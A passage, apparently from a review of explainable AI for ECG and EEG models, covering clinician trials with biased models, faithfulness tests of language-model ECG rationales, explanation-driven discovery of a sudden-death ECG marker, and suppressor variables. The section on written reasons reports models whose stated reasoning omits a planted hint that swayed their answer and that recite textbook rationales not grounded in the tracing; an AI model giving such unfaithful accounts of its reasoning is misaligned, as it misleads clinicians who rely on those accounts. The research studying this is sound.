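Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes both a recovery of almost two-thirds of the loss and a further drop in accuracy, so the study gives no good evidence that clinicians used the heatmaps to catch the errors.

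These heatmaps did show that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to estimate age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model, which associated heart failure with being overweight and whose heatmaps highlighted body fat.

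So the bail experiment failed at the first step of the argument, and the X-ray experiment failed at a later one, though the results don't show which. Clinicians may not have looked closely at the heatmaps, may not have understood that highlighted bones meant age, or may have understood and still let the prediction sway them. Adding a group of clinicians who read "this model predicts pneumonia from the patient's age" would help separate these possibilities. If they rejected the biased predictions, the problem would be how heatmaps present the reason.

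Other studies of medical images also provide little evidence that explanations help users catch an AI's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study could not test whether explanations help people catch errors.

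### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and that hospitals should instead test models thoroughly. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite them for the warning that explanations added after training can create an illusion of understanding. The philosopher Alex John London had also put accuracy before explanation in 2019, pointing out that doctors have prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium for decades without fully knowing how they work. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* contrasts Rudin's view with that of Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors must use whatever gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

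Validation measures average performance, so it does not show a clinician whether a particular prediction is wrong. A model, unlike a drug, may also depend on one hospital's machines. But heatmaps have not been shown to identify wrong predictions either. Other methods might flag them, such as uncertainty estimates or warnings that a recording is unlike the training data, and researchers can check whether these warnings accompany errors. Present evidence favours putting validation first.

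Others defend explanations as side information that directs a clinician's attention, whether or not they show the model's reasons. A specialist used the graph of cerebral palsy risk in this way to return to a particular stretch of video. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied lay readers of radiology reports. On some tasks, both the readers and the AI gave wrong answers at first, but the readers' judgement shifted towards the correct answer after they saw an explanation of the AI's wrong one. An explanation may help by making people think again. However, these readers were not clinicians, and a doctor with half a minute per recording may not have time to reconsider.

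Sivaraman and colleagues mention further uses for explanations, such as talking to patients and justifying decisions to colleagues. Explanations used this way need to be more faithful than those that serve as simple pointers. If a doctor tells a patient that the computer raised an alarm because of a high potassium level, potassium should actually have contributed to the alarm.

### The right ST segment for the wrong reason

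Suppose a network gives a patient with chest pain a 0.92 probability of a heart attack. The heatmap highlights the ST segment in lead V3, but the network was responding to the filter setting of the emergency department's ECG machine. The doctor looks at V3, finds a markedly raised ST segment and sends the patient for urgent treatment. The heatmap was unfaithful but useful, because it pointed to a real sign of disease that the doctor could check.

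The next patient is a healthy young man recorded on the same machine. His ST segment is slightly raised, as it is in many healthy young men, and the network's output and the heatmap are the same as before. From the tracing and his symptoms, the doctor puts the probability of a heart attack at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She knows that across the hospital the network raises an alarm for 90% of heart attacks and 10% of other patients, so an alarm should multiply the odds by nine. That gives odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

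But on the emergency machine the network raises an alarm for almost everyone, so the alarm carries no information and the probability should stay at 20%. A doctor who saw only the 0.92 could make the same mistake. The heatmap makes the mistake harder to notice, because she checks the highlighted segment, finds it slightly raised and concludes that she has verified the alarm. She treats the alarm as a second reading of the ST segment, although the network did not use that segment.

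If the display had shown only "check the ST segment in V3", the advice would have been good for both patients. The harm comes from presenting the highlight as the reason for the 0.92. A disclaimer may not prevent this, since the law students had one too.

### Written reasons for an ECG reading

Large language models can now give written reasons for an ECG reading, which are easier to understand than a heatmap. A model might write, "Left bundle branch block, because the QRS complex lasts 140 milliseconds and the R wave is notched in V6." Both findings may be true of the patient even if the model used neither to reach the diagnosis. It may have recognised the shape of the waveform in lead V1 and then listed the textbook features of the condition.

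In some systems, the written explanation can't have caused the diagnosis because it is generated afterwards. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which a convolutional network classifies the ECG, GradCAM produces a heatmap, and a separate language model then writes the report.

When a single model writes its reasoning before its answer, the text can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) points out that the example explanations used for training often come from another language model that received the diagnosis but never saw the ECG. A model trained on them can learn to repeat textbook descriptions. Common grading methods have a similar weakness. For example, the scoring guide in *ECG-R1* (2026), which presents a language model specialised in ECGs, awards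 points for citing ECG findings, linking them to diagnoses and following a clinician's approach, but doesn't test whether those findings led the model to its answer.

Oh and colleagues tested whether models can justify their diagnoses. Their benchmark has more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses. A model first predicts whether the patient has a particular condition. It must then choose a criterion, assess whether the ECG meets it, identify the leads, waves or measurements that show this, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. It repeats these steps for each finding the diagnosis requires.

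On the PTB-XL cases, the best version of ECG-R1 answered 86% of the opening questions correctly but completed only 6.4% of the full chains without an error. No model exceeded 7%. Two physicians completed 51% to 76% on a subset of the cases, so the task is difficult but possible.

The researchers then withheld the ECG. ECG-R1's accuracy on the opening questions fell to 50%, the same as guessing, so it had been using the tracing for its diagnoses. But the average number of steps it passed per finding, out of four, fell only from 1.79 to 1.51. Some of this stability is unsurprising, because choosing a criterion requires only textbook knowledge, and a guess about whether the ECG meets it will often be right. Even so, seeing the tracing added little to the model's ability to support its answer. The physicians averaged 3.4 to 3.8 steps. These results show that the models often reach a diagnosis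 without being able to locate the evidence that a written rationale would cite. Because the benchmark uses set questions, it can't show what caused a model's answer in any one case.

General-purpose models also have trouble with the ST segment, which is central to many rationales about heart attacks. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 ECGs to five such models, five times each. The models classified the ST segment and T wave correctly in 20% to 42% of attempts, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 62%. The model that gave the most consistent answers across repeated attempts had the lowest overall accuracy. Thirteen recordings are too few to rank the models, and newer models may do better.

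A simpler check is to replace the ECG with noise. *ECG-LLM* (2026) reports that this made its model's text clinically incoherent, and that the model declined to make a diagnosis when given no ECG. These results show that the text depends on the recording, but the model may be using the recording only to recognise the condition and then reciting its textbook signs. *ELF* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance and rightly warns that this doesn't show that the model understands the signal.

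To test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 written medical exam questions and three commercial models from 2025. They blanked out one step of a model's stated reasoning at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the stated reasons don't affect the answer than it seems, because a good doctor would often reach the same diagnosis with one clue missing too.

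Their experiment with hints is more convincing. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Explanations from two of the models almost never mentioned the hint, and those from the third mentioned it about half the time. The explanations often left out something that had strongly influenced the answer. The words "suspected heart attack" on an ECG request form could influence a model in the same way, even if its rationale mentions only the ST segment.

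Basu (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, proposes a more direct test for models that read medical images. The test edits a clinically meaningful detail in the model's reasoning, feeds the edited text back and checks whether the answer changes to match. It also attributes the same edited text to different sources, such as a senior radiologist or a medical student, to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the source's authority. For an ECG, a researcher could change "QRS 140 milliseconds" to "QRS 90 milliseconds" in the text, and separately narrow the QRS complex in the recording. If the answer responds to both changes, the stated reason probably affects the answer.

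Even when the written reasoning affects the answer, it may be poor. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) finds that models often answer questions about medical images less accurately when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. In those cases, the written reasoning probably makes the answers worse.

*CARE-ECG* (2026) bases its written explanations on quantities that the system derives from the ECG and uses in its diagnosis. If the diagnosis really depends on those quantities, the explanation can report its actual cause. Someone still has to check that each quantity measures what its name suggests.

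### What user support requires

An explanation meant to support a clinician should first improve decisions compared with the prediction alone, without making clinicians more likely to follow wrong predictions. A trial could also include a group that sees deliberately wrong explanations. If these work as well as the real ones, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

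A display that only directs attention doesn't have to be faithful to the model, but it must be accurate about the patient. The trial should also check that it doesn't draw attention away from other findings. For example, a highlight on the ST segment could distract a clinician from a dangerously long QT interval.

An explanation must be faithful when the display presents it as the model's reason, or when clinicians use it to decide whether a prediction is wrong. It must then be faithful for the individual patient, since a method that is accurate on average may fail on the unusual recordings where errors are most common. Developers should therefore test faithfulness separately on the model's mistakes. The explanation must also identify the property the model used, such as the width of a wave or the patient's age, because the clinicians who saw highlighted bones had the right location and still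 followed the prediction.

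## Finding new medical knowledge in a trained model

Neural networks can find signs of disease in an ECG that cardiologists cannot see, and they may detect more than their developers trained them to find. Shaulian and colleagues report that the network of Attia and colleagues flagged some patients for a weak left ventricle despite a normal ultrasound, and that these patients were more likely to develop one later. Another network recognises patients prone to atrial fibrillation from ECGs that show a normal rhythm.

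*Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) describes a network that predicts death within a year with an AUROC of 0.847, using nearly 1.8 million ECGs from about 400,000 patients. It outperformed a model that received 39 standard ECG measurements and diagnoses instead of the raw voltages, so the voltages probably contain information that the standard measurements leave out. Cardiologists generally could not see the patterns behind the network's predictions, even after studying 240 labelled pairs of ECGs that it had classified correctly.

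A hospital could use such a network as a risk score without knowing how it works, but physiologists can do little with it because it gives them no feature to measure in other patients or trace back to a cause.

### From a prediction to a finding

Cardiologists have often made discoveries by noticing an unusual tracing. In 1986, Pedro Brugada saw a dolphin-shaped waveform in the ECG of a three-year-old boy who had had several cardiac arrests. Other patients had the same pattern, and later experiments suggested that sodium channels, the pores that let sodium into heart cells, cause the electrical instability. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, point out that people who search for such patterns by eye miss some and imagine others. A network can find correlations more reliably, but it doesn't give researchers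 an unusual tracing to investigate.

Getting from a network to a medical finding takes five steps:

1. **Predict.** Researchers train a network and check on unseen patients that it predicts the outcome better than known measurements do.
2. **Explain.** They find out which property of the recording changes the prediction.
3. **State a hypothesis in measurable terms.** "The QRS complex matters" is too vague to test. "Patients whose QRS complex ends in a gentle slope die suddenly more often" can be tested once somebody has defined the slope.
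4. **Test it without the network.** They measure the feature in new patients and compare it with what happened to them, allowing for age, sex and known warning signs.
5. **Look for a mechanism.** They ask what in the body could produce both the feature and the outcome.

Even an explanation that misdescribes the network can lead to a true finding, because the hypothesis it suggests is tested on new patients. A faithful explanation can also lead to a false hypothesis, because a network may rely on something from which we can learn little about the body.

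Research on age estimation shows how much work remains after a successful prediction. Boubekki and colleagues propose using explanations of age estimates to look for unknown patterns, and they apply their clustering method to a network whose estimates are wrong by 8.7 years on average. If this network estimates that a 60-year-old is 69, the patient's heart may have aged early, or the network may have made a typical error. Only the patient's later health can help to distinguish between these explanations. In 2025, Hempel and colleagues reported that signs of ageing in the ECG are associated with cardiovascular risk, so estimated age may be a useful marker. To learn what has aged, however, a researcher still needs to identify a feature, such as a longer PR interval, and test whether it predicts disease among people of the same age.

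### Sorting heart attacks by their explanations

Wagner and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal subtypes of a disease, starting with a distinction that cardiologists already know. They trained a network to sort ECGs into five broad categories, including "heart attack". The training labels did not distinguish heart attacks that had scarred the front wall of the heart (anterior) from those that had scarred the lower wall (inferior).

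They then used software to divide 702 recordings labelled only as anterior heart attacks and 1,250 labelled only as inferior ones into two clusters. They did this separately for the patients' typical heartbeats, the network's hidden features and its saliency maps, which they had aligned by heartbeat. In each case, they first compressed the data to the main directions that together accounted for 75% of its variation.

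| Method | Recordings assigned to the right type |
|---|---|
| Clustering saliency maps | 90% |
| Clustering heartbeats | 75% |
| Calling every heart attack inferior | 64% |
| Clustering hidden features | 61% |

The third row shows the result of guessing "inferior heart attack" every time, without clustering, which is correct for 1,250 of the 1,952 recordings. The hidden features did slightly worse than this constant guess, and the heartbeats did only 11 percentage points better.

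The maps plausibly did best because a saliency map plays down differences between patients' heartbeats that don't affect the "heart attack" output, such as those caused by body build and the position of the heart. The hidden features came from late in the network, which had learned to give both types the same label and may have discarded much of the difference between them by then.

The 90% is an optimistic estimate of what the method could achieve in a real discovery. Wagner and colleagues tried several clustering algorithms and settings and kept those that best matched the known labels, which they acknowledge gives the best achievable score. A researcher looking for unknown subtypes has no labels to guide the choice, and other settings might divide the same patients by sex or by ECG machine. All three kinds of data had the same advantage, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the 90%.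 The two types are also fairly easy to tell apart because they affect different leads.

This experiment covers prediction and explanation. It shows that the method can recover a known distinction, but it produced no new hypothesis to test.

### The women whose heart attacks may not have happened

Wagner and colleagues next applied the method to anteroseptal heart attacks, which affect the front of the heart and the wall between the ventricles. PTB-XL doesn't divide this diagnosis into subtypes. For both networks, the maps formed two clusters that differed mainly in leads V1 to V3. In one cluster, the R peak was missing, which suggests a scar through the full thickness of the heart muscle. In the other, a small R peak remained in at least two of the three leads.

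With the small network, the researchers then noticed that women made up 69% of the cluster with remaining R peaks, compared with 53% of all patients with this diagnosis. The network also gave patients in this cluster a lower average probability of an anterior heart attack (0.27, compared with 0.72 for all patients with the anteroseptal label) and a higher average probability of a normal ECG (0.41, compared with 0.09).

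A detailed review of ten women's ECGs from the cluster supported the network's low confidence in their heart attack labels. The slow growth of the R wave across the chest leads indicated a heart attack by the standards used when PTB-XL was created, but these ECGs would now count as normal variants.

The evidence for a link with sex is weak. With the deeper network, women made up 55% of the corresponding cluster, barely more than the 53% overall. The review also covered only ten recordings, and Wagner and colleagues do not report a similar review of men or of women from the other cluster.

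They suggest that the small network was more revealing because it had less capacity. The deeper one could learn almost any pattern in the labels, including an outdated rule. That rule conflicted with what normal ECGs look like, and because the small network could not fully reconcile the two, the conflict showed in its probabilities. If so, the most accurate network isn't always the best one to study.

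The finding leads to the hypothesis that many women with small R peaks in V1 to V3 and this old label have no scar. Testing this would require heart scans of new patients, which the work does not include. The work also offers no mechanism. Cardiologists had already changed their standards, so the method found an error in the dataset more than a new fact about the heart.

Boubekki and colleagues found another labelling error. Their network predicted changes in the ST segment and T wave of a PTB-XL recording labelled as normal. Puzzled, they reviewed the tracing and saw abnormal Q waves from an old heart attack that the original reader had missed. Correcting such labels is valuable because wrong labels also distort later studies that use the data.

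As in an audit, a cluster of unusual maps alone doesn't show whether the patients share a disease, a labelling error or an artefact. The method also relies on aligned heartbeats, so it can't be applied directly to EEGs.

### Drawing the change instead of highlighting it

A researcher who compares two clusters still has to work out by eye how the waveforms differ. Generative methods draw the difference.

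Many of them use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a heartbeat x into a shorter list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into a heartbeat x̂. Training minimises

difference(x, x̂) + β × penalty(z)

The first term makes the copy resemble the original. The second keeps the lists for different patients close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a small change in z usually produces another plausible heartbeat. The weight β sets the balance between the two.

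If z contains only a few numbers, a cardiologist can adjust one of them and see how the heartbeat drawn by the model changes. Van de Leur and colleagues described a model of this kind for ECGs in 2022. A simple formula can then predict a disease from the numbers. For example, the formula might multiply the seventh number by 0.8 and add the result to the log-odds of a weak ventricle, and raising that number might widen the QRS complex in the drawing. The cardiologist can then see both how much the number affects the prediction and how it changes the heartbeat. But a single number may change the T wave as well as the QRS complex, and the drawing doesn't show which change is medically important.

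The decoder can also draw counterfactuals for a separate network that predicts risk. Schlegel and Seidl call these latent-space methods, because they change the compressed list instead of the voltages. Starting with the list for a real patient, the software repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the predicted risk most:

new z = z + η × (gradient of risk(decoder(z)) with respect to z)

Because the step size η is small, the search produces a series of heartbeats with gradually increasing risk, as predicted by the network. The decoder has learned to generate heartbeats, so this search is less likely to end in a meaningless disturbance than a search that changes the voltages directly. However, the decoder can't generate a feature it never learned, and autoencoders tend to smooth out sharp details.

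### A network that predicts sudden cardiac death

Obermeyer and colleagues used this approach in the most complete case of discovery so far. In sudden cardiac death, a very fast or chaotic rhythm usually stops the ventricles from pumping. An implanted defibrillator can end the rhythm with a shock, but doctors have to know in advance who needs one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement that shows whether the left ventricle is weak. Most people who die suddenly never had this measurement, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of its result never deliver a life-saving shock.

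The team collected 441,614 ECGs, nearly every one recorded in one Swedish region from 2010 to 2016, and linked them to death certificates. A neural network learned from these data to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the network was an ordinary "workhorse" and that the data were the interesting part.

Before any analysis, the researchers set aside the data of 40% of the patients. They did not use these data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. They then retrained the network on the other 60% and applied it to the held-out patients without further changes. Among those under 80 without a defibrillator, it reached an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard cardiovascular risk score.

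Among the 2.2% of ECGs that the network rated riskiest, the rate of sudden death within a year was 7.0%, compared with 4.6% for patients with a known weak ventricle. Of this high-risk group, 86.1% were not known to have a weak ventricle, partly because most people in the study had never had the heart ultrasound that would show it. High-risk patients whose ultrasound was normal still had a sudden death rate of 6.4%.

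Despite the number of ECGs in the locked data, only 143 patients died suddenly within a year of one, so these figures rest on few deaths. The network also misses most such deaths. The published *Peer Review File* (2026) reports that an earlier version flagged 20.4% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death within a year, slightly more than the 18.1% flagged by checking for a weak ventricle.

Datasets from the United States and Taiwan help to rule out simpler explanations of the result. Their ECGs came from General Electric systems, while the Swedish ECGs came from a Philips system, so the network can't have relied only on a quirk of the Philips recordings. In the US data, where the cause of death was unknown, the network predicted diagnoses of dangerous ventricular rhythms with an AUROC of 0.822.

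In Taiwan, hospital staff had investigated the cause of each cardiac arrest. The network separated patients who later had an arrest due to an abnormal rhythm from other emergency patients with an AUROC of 0.767. For arrests with other causes, such as lung disease, the AUROC was only 0.582. This gap suggests that the network was not just recognising very sick people, since it should then have done well on both.

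The researchers also found that high-risk patients who already had defibrillators died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected, given their risk and a doctor's decision to give them a device. The same calculation for patients with a weak ventricle gave a reduction of 67.5%, within the range of 50% to 88% found in randomised trials. These results suggest that many sudden deaths among high-risk patients are preventable. However, doctors do not choose at random who receives a defibrillator, so only a trial can show whether the network's high-risk patients should receive one.

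### What the riskier heartbeats looked like

None of this shows what the network had found, so Obermeyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder that compresses a single 12-lead heartbeat into 512 numbers. They picked 56 heartbeats at random and changed each one for up to 2,000 rounds, stopping earlier if its predicted risk reached the 90th percentile. This took hours per heartbeat.

Some of the changes were known signs of heart disease. The heart's average electrical direction turned to the left, and the R wave grew more slowly than usual across the chest leads. It is reassuring but not surprising that both raised the predicted risk.

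Another change appeared in lead aVL, which records the heart's electrical activity from the upper left. In the low-risk heartbeat, the voltage falls steeply from the R peak into a sharp S wave. In the high-risk version, the S wave is gone and the R wave ends in a slurred, gentler slope. As far as the researchers know, nobody had described this pattern before. A saliency map highlighted the same region but did not show what was special about it.

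The drawings came from a second network, so they do not strictly explain the one that made the predictions on the locked data. The two networks have the same design, but the predicting network reads ten seconds of ECG and learned from 60% of the patients, while the second reads single heartbeats and learned from an earlier, smaller part of the data. An auditor could not accept this substitution. Because the second network reads single heartbeats, the drawings also can't show anything about the rhythm from one beat to the next.

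The missing S wave and gentle slope could also be artifacts of the autoencoder, which tends to smooth sharp details. The researchers found similar differences when they compared real high-risk and low-risk heartbeats, so smoothing is unlikely to be the full explanation. The slope still needs to be measured in real patients to show that it is related to death.

### Measuring the slope without the network

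To turn the pattern into a measurable feature, Obermeyer and colleagues take the voltages v₁, v₂, … in lead aVL from the R peak to the end of the QRS complex. They calculate the average size of the change from one point to the next, and the average size of the change in that change:

first difference = average of |vₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

second difference = average of |(vₜ₊₂ − vₜ₊₁) − (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)|

A sharp ending might have voltages of 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.0 millivolts. The changes are −0.6, −0.7 and 0.3, and their average size, the first difference, is 1.6 / 3 = 0.53. The changes in those changes are −0.1 and 1.0, so the second difference is 1.1 / 2 = 0.55. For a slurred ending of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0, the two values are 0.33 and 0.10.

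Low values were associated with more sudden deaths in Sweden and more cases of dangerous heart rhythms in the United States. In Taiwan the association was about as strong but not statistically significant, probably because there were few cases. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for standard ECG measurements, including the width of the QRS complex.

One reviewer asked how much the new feature adds to the familiar leftward turn of the heart's electrical direction. The team compared the two in the Swedish data, measuring each in standard deviations. The coefficients were −0.101 for the first difference and −0.082 for the electrical direction, so the two contribute about equally. The second difference's coefficient, −0.035 with a standard error of 0.027, was not clearly different from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gentler slope than for less bending.

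Because the feature is a formula, other researchers can test it on their own patients without access to the network. This matters because the same reviewer complained that the network's weights were not available.

### How little of the prediction the slope accounts for

The team's reply to another reviewer shows that the network's performance is not as closely tied to a change in a single lead as the reviewer had thought. The reviewer had found such a close link surprising. These results come from the earlier version of the network. About 0.5% of the ECGs in this comparison were followed by a sudden death within a year.

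| Predictor | AUROC | Rate of sudden death in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network that reads only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |

The slope picks out people with about three times the average risk, while the full network picks out people with nearly 12 times the average. Most of what the network uses is therefore still unexplained. The researchers say they chose the slope to suggest a physiological hypothesis and that it is only a simple stand-in for the shape they saw in the drawings.

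The same measurements also predicted death about as well in most other leads as in lead aVL, and slightly better in some, such as lead III. Networks given a single lead reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82, whichever lead it was. The researchers had noticed the change in aVL because it is easy to see there. They admit that the similar results across leads challenged what they had believed, and they now think the cause is spread throughout the heart muscle.

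The drawing correctly showed that the slope in aVL changes when the predicted risk rises. But people looking at it noticed the most visible change and mistakenly assumed that it was the most important one. Testing the same feature in the other leads corrected that assumption, which led to a better idea of the cause.

### Scar tissue as a possible cause

The proposed cause is fibrosis, a build-up of collagen between heart muscle cells. Collagen doesn't conduct electricity, so if small deposits were scattered through the muscle, the electrical wave would split around each one and become more disorganised as it travelled. A lead that picks up the wave clearly at first would then record a weaker, less sharp signal towards the end, much like the slurred slope. This disturbed conduction could also trigger a deadly rhythm.

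So far, this is based on a thought experiment with a simplified sheet of heart cells. To look for evidence in patients, the researchers used heart MRI scans that a small number of people in the Swedish data had already had. Reviewers who did not know the predicted risk found subtle, widespread signs of possible fibrosis significantly more often in people whose predicted risk was in the top 10%. The cardiologists' notes on high-risk patients never mentioned these signs.

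The scans link fibrosis to the network's prediction, but not directly to the slope. Since the slope accounts for only a small part of the prediction, the network could be responding to fibrosis through another feature, and the slope could have a different cause. Comparing the slope with the scans would be a better test. The pattern may also differ in the general population, since people who receive a heart scan usually have suspected heart disease.

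Obermeyer and colleagues have completed the prediction and the explanation, stated a measurable hypothesis and found support for it in one independent group of patients. Their work on the mechanism has only begun, and they call it speculative. Scans often miss widespread, subtle fibrosis, and only a tissue sample from the heart can confirm it, so the researchers propose comparing ECGs with such samples. If patients with a gentler slope have no more collagen than others of the same age and sex, the slope may still be a useful warning sign, but researchers will have to look for another cause.

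## When a true account of the model misdescribes the body

The researchers who found the gentler slope in lead aVL still had to test it on patients, as they would have even with a perfectly faithful explanation of their network. A model predicts well partly by finding the signal and partly by removing noise, so a measurement that only helps to remove noise can strongly affect the model's predictions and have no connection with the disease.

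### A channel that matters but carries no signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show the problem with two recording channels. In their example the noise is a heartbeat, but eye movements, a common nuisance in EEGs, work the same way:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the brain signal and d is the noise from the eyes. Suppose they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model given only channel 1 does best by halving it, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.5. Channel 2 alone is useless for predicting s. A model given both channels can recover s exactly by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, so the best weights are (1, −1).

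A faithful explanation must give both channels equal importance in this model. A neuroscientist who read it as a map of the brain would look for a signal source near the second electrode and find nothing. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and might remove the wrong tissue. Engineers who want a paralysed patient to control a computer don't face this problem, because they only need the output to be right.

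A channel almost uncorrelated with the experimental condition can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the other only 0.04. The best classifier reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

It's hard to say whether such a model "uses" the eye channel. If an analyst changes only that channel (channel 2), the output changes. But if the person moves their eyes, both channels change by the same amount and the output stays the same, because the model relies on the eye channel to cancel the effect of eye movement.

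### Turning weights into a description of the source

The weights describe how to combine the channels to recover the signal. The neuroscientist wants to know the reverse, which is how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues prove that one can get from the first to the second by multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ, and dividing by the variance of the output:

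a = Σw / Var(output)

In the example, channel 1 has a variance of 2, one from each source. Channel 2 has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the channels is 1 because they share the eye noise. The output is s, so its variance is 1, and

[[2, 1], [1, 1]] × (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The result, called an activation pattern, correctly shows that the brain signal appears in channel 1 and not in channel 2.

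Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distracting signal was much stronger than the one of interest. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. They also analysed a five-minute EEG from a person resting with closed eyes in a parked car. They extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong brain wave that appears at rest, and tried to explain each with a single electrical source in the head. The activation patterns fitted such a source with correlations of at least 0.96, but the weights reached 0.56 at best. The weights were always largest over the middle of the head, although three of the components came from the back.

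*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, a paper on decoding imagined hand movements, also recommends computing the patterns and checking that they lie over the brain areas that control movement.

An activation pattern depends on how well the model's output excludes noise. If some eye noise remains in the output, the eye channel will reappear in the pattern. The formula also applies only to linear models. For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which a researcher could calculate without training a model.

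### How popular methods score the eye channel

Suppose the brain signal is 1 and the eye noise is 2 at some moment, so the channels read 3 and 2 and the model correctly outputs 1. The methods that earlier sections applied to ECGs would give these results, if both sources are normally distributed:

| Method | Channel 1 (brain and eyes) | Channel 2 (eyes only) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
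| Interventional Shapley scores | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley scores | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Deletion: rise in average squared error when the channel is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the activation pattern assigns zero to the eye channel. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived general formulas for a similar problem, where a model must separate two classes despite correlated noise. They call an input like the eye channel a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP and counterfactuals all gave the suppressor some importance. So did permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the model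 performs.

The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. Small changes in how a score is computed can alter this result. One version of the Shapley score, which divides up the share of variation that the model explains, gave the suppressor zero when Wilming and colleagues used one model trained on all the inputs, but not when they trained a separate model for each set of inputs.

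The methods in the first group all describe the model correctly. Deleting the eye channel does make the predictions worse, so the channel's high score would pass a deletion test. A better test of faithfulness therefore can't solve this problem.

How often this problem arises in practice is less clear. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear model with two inputs, and they don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the target. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), says that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from each field. For ECGs, one could add a known disease signal and a known source of noise to real recordings and see which the explanations highlight.

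### Must an important feature be associated with the disease?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should first ask what a particular user needs to know, define it mathematically, and only then design a method and test it on data with a known answer. In their view, the field works in the opposite order, with researchers inventing an algorithm, calling its output "importance" and then looking for uses.

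They offer one requirement as a start, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the target:

feature j is important ⇒ feature j and the target are not independent

They consider this necessary for discovery but not sufficient, since a feature can be associated with a disease without causing it. They also consider it necessary for audits. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then correct for age when judging whether a patient's pressure is unusually high. An auditor who sees that age is important might wrongly conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in images, where attribution scores alone can't distinguish a shortcut from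 a correction.

The same doubt applies to the age and sex concepts that changed the predictions of ECG networks trained on PTB-XL. Sex is associated with the labels in that dataset, so the networks may well use it as evidence for a label. But they could also use it to correct for differences in normal wave heights, and the concept scores don't show which they do.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out a weakness in the requirement. Two features can each be unassociated with the target yet determine it together. Suppose two conduction faults each affect half of all patients, independently of each other, and a rhythm disorder occurs in patients who have exactly one of them. Half of the patients with the first fault have the disorder, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of the second fault. A method that satisfied the association property would give neither fault any importance, although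 together they fully explain the disorder.

Doctors read many signs in combination. Arends and colleagues give the example of a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3, which may be harmless alone but suggests a blocked artery when other leads show the opposite change. The raised segment has some association with heart attacks by itself, so it would pass the requirement, but that association would understate its value when read with the other leads.

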